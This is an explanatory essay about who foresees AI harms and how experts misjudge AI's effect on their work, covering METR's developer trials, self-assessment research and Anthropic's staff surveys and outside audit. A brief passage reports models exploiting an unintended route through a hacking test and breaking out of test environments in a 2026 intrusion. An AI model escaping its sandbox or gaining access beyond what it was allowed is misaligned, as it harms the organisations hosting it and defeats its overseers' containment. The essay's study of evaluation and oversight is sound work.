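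The farmers didn't foresee the scientists' mistake about soil chemistry, and they had no special knowledge of radiation. Collins and Evans use the case to separate two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is enough skill to add something to a field, and interactional expertise is enough understanding to hold a useful conversation with people who have that skill. The farmers had contributory expertise in hill farming, gained through experience instead of qualifications. The scientists had too little interactional expertise in farming to use what the farmers knew. On this account, the public in general has no special insight, and someone from London who had never kept sheep would have had nothing to add.

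Østergaard's warning fits this description, since he knew how delusions form and didn't need to know how to train a language model. Teachers have a similar advantage in schools. For *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), researchers interviewed educators and companies that sell educational technology. The interviewees raised harms that general lists of AI risks leave out, including extra work for teachers, less freedom in how they teach, and pupils learning less.

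Researchers can also learn about harms by reading what people outside the field write online. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a list of AI harms from Reddit posts. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so even this method misses many affected people. The researchers, who work in AI safety, acknowledge that they concentrated on harms that better design might reduce, and that labour economists or environmental scientists might have emphasised others.

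Companies that pay attention only to their customers can miss harms to other people. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most reported incidents harmed people who weren't using the system. Loss of autonomy was the most common category, and in all but one of those cases the victim was someone other than the user. With sexual deepfakes, for example, a satisfied customer of a face-swapping app may be the person doing the harm.

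### What insiders see first

Outsiders' knowledge has limits too. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 Americans scenarios based partly on real incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as how developers collect and use data. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), participants who had to come up with uses of AI barely mentioned risks from its technical capabilities, probably because they knew little about AI development. The researchers used a language model to produce a more varied list.

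One of the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so nobody outside the company could have assessed it. Insiders also see tests go wrong. In September 2024 OpenAI disclosed that when the target in a hacking test failed to start, its o1-preview model found an unintended way through the test system to get the answer. The company called this harmless but noted that the model had gathered extra resources when it couldn't reach its goal directly. In hindsight, the incident resembled the July 2026 intrusion on a smaller scale.

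People who have this information may still fail to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. METR, which had built none of the models, gave the clearest public warning, as one would expect from Lahsen's study of climate modellers.

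Insiders also see trends in capability early, which can lead them to warn too soon. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Spammers and propagandists did start using language models a few years later, but by then the models were far more capable.

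### Lucky guesses and false alarms

The table on foresight lists only harms that happened, so it counts correct warnings but not false ones. If 1,000 commentators each warn of one harm, chosen at random from 50 that sound equally plausible, and six of the 50 later happen, about 120 commentators will have named one of the six without any foresight. Journalists looking for someone who predicted the latest incident will therefore find one.

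One prominent warning that went wrong came from the World Economic Forum. In January 2024 it published a survey of about 1,500 experts and leaders, who ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The report linked this to AI and to a year in which several billion people could vote. Deepfakes did appear, including a phone call to New Hampshire voters that imitated President Biden's voice. But Meta later said AI-made content was less than 1% of the false election, political and social material its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive.

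Meta has an interest in playing down the problem and could count only what fact-checkers found. The warnings may also have helped, since US regulators banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited automated calls within weeks of the New Hampshire incident. Still, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had argued in October 2023 that the fears were overblown, because false information was already plentiful and its influence was limited by how few people wanted it. They study how people use news, and that knowledge turned out to be more relevant than knowing how realistic the videos would become.

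The other failed warning came from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most distinguished researchers. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but ten years later hospitals still employed and trained radiologists. Hinton knew more about the software than about radiologists' work, which includes much more than reading images.

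A fair comparison of two groups would count the harms they missed as well as their false alarms. Suppose there are six harms to predict. One group predicts five of them in 100 warnings, while a more cautious group predicts two in four warnings. Suppose also that people act on every warning, that acting on a correct one prevents the harm with no loss, and that each missed harm causes a loss of 100. If each false alarm causes a loss of 2, following the first group leads to a total loss of 290 (one missed harm and 95 false alarms), and following the second leads to 404. If each false alarm causes a loss of 5, the totals are 575 and 410, and the cautious group becomes the better guide. Nobody has made such a count for AI's critics or its developers, partly because nobody keeps a list of warnings that proved wrong.

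Anyone making such a count would also have to decide how to classify people who have been both insiders and outsiders. Gebru worked for Microsoft when *Gender Shades* came out, then for Google, and since 2021 has run an independent research institute. Counting former employees as outsiders gives outsiders credit for what those employees learned inside, but some could speak freely only after they left, which is hidden if they are counted as insiders. It seems fairest to record what each person knew and whom they worked for when they gave the warning.

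## How experts misjudge their own knowledge and performance

People who build AI also use it at work, but they may misjudge how much it helps them. In a randomised trial by the AI evaluator METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had cut their working time by a fifth, when it had lengthened that time by about as much. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The programmers' misjudgement still matters because AI companies use their staff's impressions to help decide how dangerous a model is.

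### A trial in which slower work felt faster

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. The developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.

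For each task, a computer then chose at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use any AI tools they liked or no generative AI at all. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. The AI tools dated from February to June 2025 and were mainly the code editor Cursor and two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers described each task before the random choice, so splitting a job into smaller pieces or producing longer code could not by itself make AI look useful.

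The table shows what each group expected or believed, and what that would mean for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% | 80 minutes |
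| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The machine-learning experts included staff of frontier labs. They had a detailed description of the trial and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast, yet they did no better than the economists. Knowing how the models worked evidently didn't help them predict what the models would do for a programmer. The developers were closer to the work and made a smaller error, but they were still wrong about the direction of the effect. After doing the tasks, they moved their estimate only four points closer to the measured result.

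The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. So they could generally tell a long task from a short one, but not whether AI made it shorter. A likely reason is that developers learn how long a task took when they finish it, but never how long the same task would have taken with AI instead of without it, or the reverse.

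Screen recordings suggest that the extra time went on writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel quicker, although the trial didn't test this.

The sample of 16 developers was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Even if the slowdown were only 2%, the developers' belief would have been wrong by 22 percentage points. The developers also reported their own working times, so the result depends partly on self-report, although the recordings provide a check. They knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new or unfamiliar projects.

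One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, admits to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, the trial may have overstated the slowdown. The missing tasks can't easily explain why the developers' beliefs differed from the measured results, because METR asked them only about the tasks in the trial, though some may have been thinking of their wider work when they answered.

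### Newer tools and measures of output

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to cut task times by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones, though neither result ruled out the possibility that AI had no effect. METR thinks both figures are probably too low and calls the data unreliable, because many developers would no longer agree to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

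This confidence in AI made it harder to test whether the confidence was justified, so other researchers have counted what developers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each got accepted per month. The company reached the target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

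The number of changes each reviewer had to check also doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes the company later reversed had not risen by April 2026, so the lighter checking had caused no visible harm by then. A developer there who felt twice as productive may have been right about their own output, but was probably not counting the extra reviewing it created for colleagues.

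The gain also depends on which product a researcher counts. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. After adopting all three generations of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers' output grew by these factors:

| Measure of output | Output after adoption, relative to before |
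|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI writes code very quickly, but people still have to review it and prepare a release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. In the four app stores they studied, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps didn't. Developers who judge AI by how much code it writes would therefore have good reason to be impressed, but would still greatly overestimate its effect on finished software.

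### Speed, value and exaggeration

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Both answers can be honest. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours, 30 on her main project and 10 on charts and dashboards. Without AI, the main project would have taken 45 hours and the charts and dashboards 115. She did 160 hours of work in 40, so she can truthfully report that AI made her four times as fast. But without AI she would have skipped the charts and dashboards. If they were worth about as much as 10 hours of unassisted work on the main project, she produced the value of 55 unassisted hours in 40, or about 1.4 times what she would have produced without AI.

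Some respondents seem to have exaggerated. METR examined the seven people who gave at least two answers of ten times or more for value. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for it, though they may have overcorrected or do work that AI helps less. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

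### What psychologists have found about self-assessment

The best-known and most disputed research on self-assessment is a set of four experiments that the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning published in 1999. Students took tests of humour, grammar or logic and guessed how they ranked. On average, those in the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of the group but guessed that they had done better than 62%. Those in the top quarter placed themselves somewhat too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice their mistakes.

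Much of this pattern would appear even if everyone had equal insight into their own ability. Suppose all the students know nothing about their rank and guess the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose average rank is the 12.5th percentile, would overestimate by 52.5 points, and the top quarter, whose average is the 87.5th, would underestimate by 22.5. Real guesses follow results only loosely, which produces a milder version of the same pattern. Luck adds to it, because the bottom quarter includes people who had a bad day and guessed from their usual performance.

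Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that the pattern Kruger and Dunning found could be explained by regression to the mean, combined with most people's belief that they are above average. Regression to the mean occurs when two measures match imperfectly, so that people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested 929 people with methods that avoid this problem, and found little sign that less intelligent people had worse insight into their intelligence. Kruger and Dunning's explanation still has support from one of their own experiments, in which a short lesson in logic helped weak students judge their earlier answers more accurately. The best-supported finding is that most people, including able ones, have only a rough idea of how they rank. This does not justify dismissing an opponent in the AI debate as too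 ignorant to recognize their own ignorance.

People also overestimate how well they can explain things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked volunteers to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. Their ratings fell after they tried to write a step-by-step explanation. In their 2002 paper, Rozenblit and Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it far stronger for mechanisms than for facts, procedures or stories. People can easily mistake familiarity with a zip for an understanding of how it works, but they notice straight away when they can't remember a capital city.

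Training does not stop people from overestimating how well they can explain a subject. In 2016 Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil found that graduates did this with topics from their own degree subject, apparently because they had forgotten the details without noticing. AI engineers may be at particular risk because they watch models work every day, but nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches most of its answers. A simple way to check an engineer's understanding is to ask them to write out, step by step, how a safeguard would stop a particular attack.

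Feeling like an expert can lead people to claim knowledge of things that don't exist. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked 100 people how well they knew 15 financial terms, three of which the researchers had invented, such as "pre-rated stocks". Those who thought they knew more about finance claimed to know more about the invented terms. In a later experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel more knowledgeable, and they then claimed more familiarity with invented places, which suggests that feeling knowledgeable causes some of the false claims. Surveys that rely on self-rated familiarity, as Field's did for AI safety terms, could measure such false claims by including a few invented terms.

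These experiments mostly tested students and volunteers, but in 2006 David Davis and colleagues reviewed 17 studies that compared physicians' self-assessments with an outside measure of competence, such as an examination. Of the 20 comparisons in these studies, 13 showed little or no relationship or an inverse one, and seven showed a positive relationship. In several studies, the physicians who assessed themselves least accurately were the least skilled or the most confident. Regression to the mean probably explains part of the result for the least skilled, but not the weak relationship overall. Davis and colleagues concluded that the profession might need to rely more on external assessment.

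### When experts judge themselves well

Weather forecasters do much better. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed that when American forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how experienced fire commanders make good decisions in seconds, held opposing views of experts. In their 2009 article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if it meets two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for visible cues to indicate what will happen next, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition is met. Weather forecasters meet both conditions because similar pressure patterns return year after year and forecasters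 learn by the next day whether it rained.

Kahneman and Klein also pointed out that a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others. This was true of the developers in METR's first trial. They had learned from thousands of finished tasks how long programming takes, but they had no such feedback about the effect of AI.

Applied to AI, the conditions suggest trusting experts on some questions much more than on others:

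| Judgement | Is the environment regular? | Is there prompt, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model's code will pass a test | Fairly, until the next model | Yes, within minutes |
| How long a familiar task will take | Yes | Yes, within hours |
| How much AI speeds up one's own work | Fairly, until the next model | No, because nobody does the same task both ways |
| Whether a safeguard will stop a skilled attacker | Partly, because attackers adapt | Only when an attack succeeds |
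| Whether a model could soon replace a junior researcher | Barely, because the tools change monthly | Months later, and only if someone tries it |
| Whether AI will cause human extinction | No | No |

Frequent new models are the main threat to the regularity that experts need to learn from experience. Respondents to METR's survey had been programming for 12 years on average but had used AI agents for only seven months. An engineer who learned in early 2025 that AI often fails on large projects would have underestimated AI a year later, so outdated experience can make experts too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

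Organisations can supply some of the missing feedback. Before each test of a new model, a lab could have its staff write down the results they expect, then score those predictions, much as weather services do. Over a year, the scores would show whose impressions were reliable.

### How Anthropic used surveys of its own staff

An organisation that judges its own products faces the same difficulties and also has a stake in the result. Anthropic has published the most detail about one such judgement in its models' system cards, which report what the models can do and how the company tested them.

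Anthropic had committed to extra precautions for any model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. It had already found it hard to show from automated tests that Claude Opus 4.5 fell short of this threshold. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed most of those tests. In one test of speeding up code, its best result exceeded the level Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

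In the survey, 16 people judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the surrounding software and tools. Anthropic reports that 11 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Several of the last five had given other answers that were inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and says they either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported the result in the card as none out of 16.

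The same people estimated that the model raised their productivity by anything from 30% to 700%. Some of this range may reflect real differences between jobs, but such a wide spread suggests they also answered the question in different ways.

Anthropic let METR examine the survey as part of an outside review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that "none" was inaccurate, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected the company to correct this in its risk report. It had several other criticisms:

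- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the survey would still have reported that none of them thought replacement likely.
- The survey began by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the crucial question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
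- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Such conversations could turn a "yes" into a "no", but never the reverse. Contacting some of the other 11 would have been a fairer check.
- Sixteen people is a small sample, and METR's own trial had made it doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their work.

METR nevertheless agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind. It based this judgment on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research.

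Staff could also err in the other direction. If they overestimate AI, as the developers in METR's trial did, a survey in which most say "not yet" is more reassuring than it looks. Anthropic also had less to gain from a "no" than the criticisms might suggest, because it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model regardless of the survey's result. It admitted its case was weaker than for any earlier model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz reacted to the reliance on a staff survey with "Yikes", but thought every other company's system was worse.

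In April 2026, Anthropic asked 18 people whether Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance after three months of improvements. This time the company held no follow-up conversations, though it suspected they would have lowered the numbers. It based its decision mainly on what it had seen of the model in daily use. Staff had also claimed early on that the model had made several major research contributions by itself. When Anthropic checked, each contribution was real but either smaller than it had first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases the model had carried out a person's plan.

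### A fourfold gain and what it would mean

Anthropic also reported that its technical staff estimated an average productivity gain of about four times from using Mythos Preview. The company was looking for signs that AI had doubled the overall pace of AI progress. It estimated that the effect was smaller than a doubling, which would require a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what staff reported.

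Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the staff had meant. They may have meant that AI helped as much as if everyone worked four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, or only that their current tasks would take four times as long without it. The second claim is much weaker, as the example of the researcher with the dashboards shows.

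The difference matters because Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, thinks the stronger claim would be alarming. It assumes that research progress rises with the speed of labour to the power of 0.55, so labour that was four times faster would make research about 2.1 times faster (4^0.55). Because it attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, AI progress would be roughly 1.75 times faster. On the same assumptions, AI progress would double if labour were 5.3 times faster, rather than 40 times. The survey's answer of four is therefore either far below the threshold for alarm or just under it, depending on whose calculation is right.

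Redwood Research doesn't believe the real gain was that large. It guesses, with low confidence, that the gain was about 1.55 times. It wants Anthropic to publish the exact question and say how seriously people took it. It would prefer that a third party survey staff at all the labs in the same way.

By September 2026 Anthropic had moved away from surveys. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it again relied most on daily use, supported by measures of progress and an internal test called CoBench. CoBench places a model at a past moment in the company's records and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Because Anthropic knows the cause, the test gives clear feedback, which an opinion survey does not. The company thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85%, though that figure is a judgement by staff.

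### Outside audit and its limits

In its outside review, METR found a misreported result and questioned wording that Anthropic's staff had presumably become used to. An outsider can also ask where a number comes from, as Feynman did after the *Challenger* accident. The strongest reason for an audit is that people who do not depend on the answer can design the measurement. Such a measurement revealed the slowdown in METR's first trial, where outside experts' intuitive estimates were even further from the truth than the developers'.

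AI companies can reply that outsiders lack the access and skill to judge a frontier model, and the same review partly supports them. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees. It did not closely examine whether AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It began the official review in March, after the model's release, and shared its final versions with Anthropic on 27 April. Some of its best evidence came from months of public use. No auditor would have such evidence before a release or for a model the company keeps to itself.

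METR had earlier but limited access to Mythos 5.1. It could test the model for ten working days, and otherwise relied mainly on a questionnaire, an interview with one staff member and benchmark scores supplied by Anthropic. METR concluded that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. It also said it suspected the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview had been too high.

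When a company argues against audits, auditors' lack of access is a weak reason, since the company decides what to show them. Their lack of skill is a stronger reason, because Anthropic's researchers know the most about their own jobs and an auditor needs their opinions. But an auditor could write neutral questions, choose whom to ask, promise anonymity and publish the full range of answers. METR also recommends asking managers and people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more soberly than the staff using the tools.

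An auditor also needs the freedom to report bad news. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that it was carrying out the review, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the result. Anthropic removed nothing from the review. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block a whole review.
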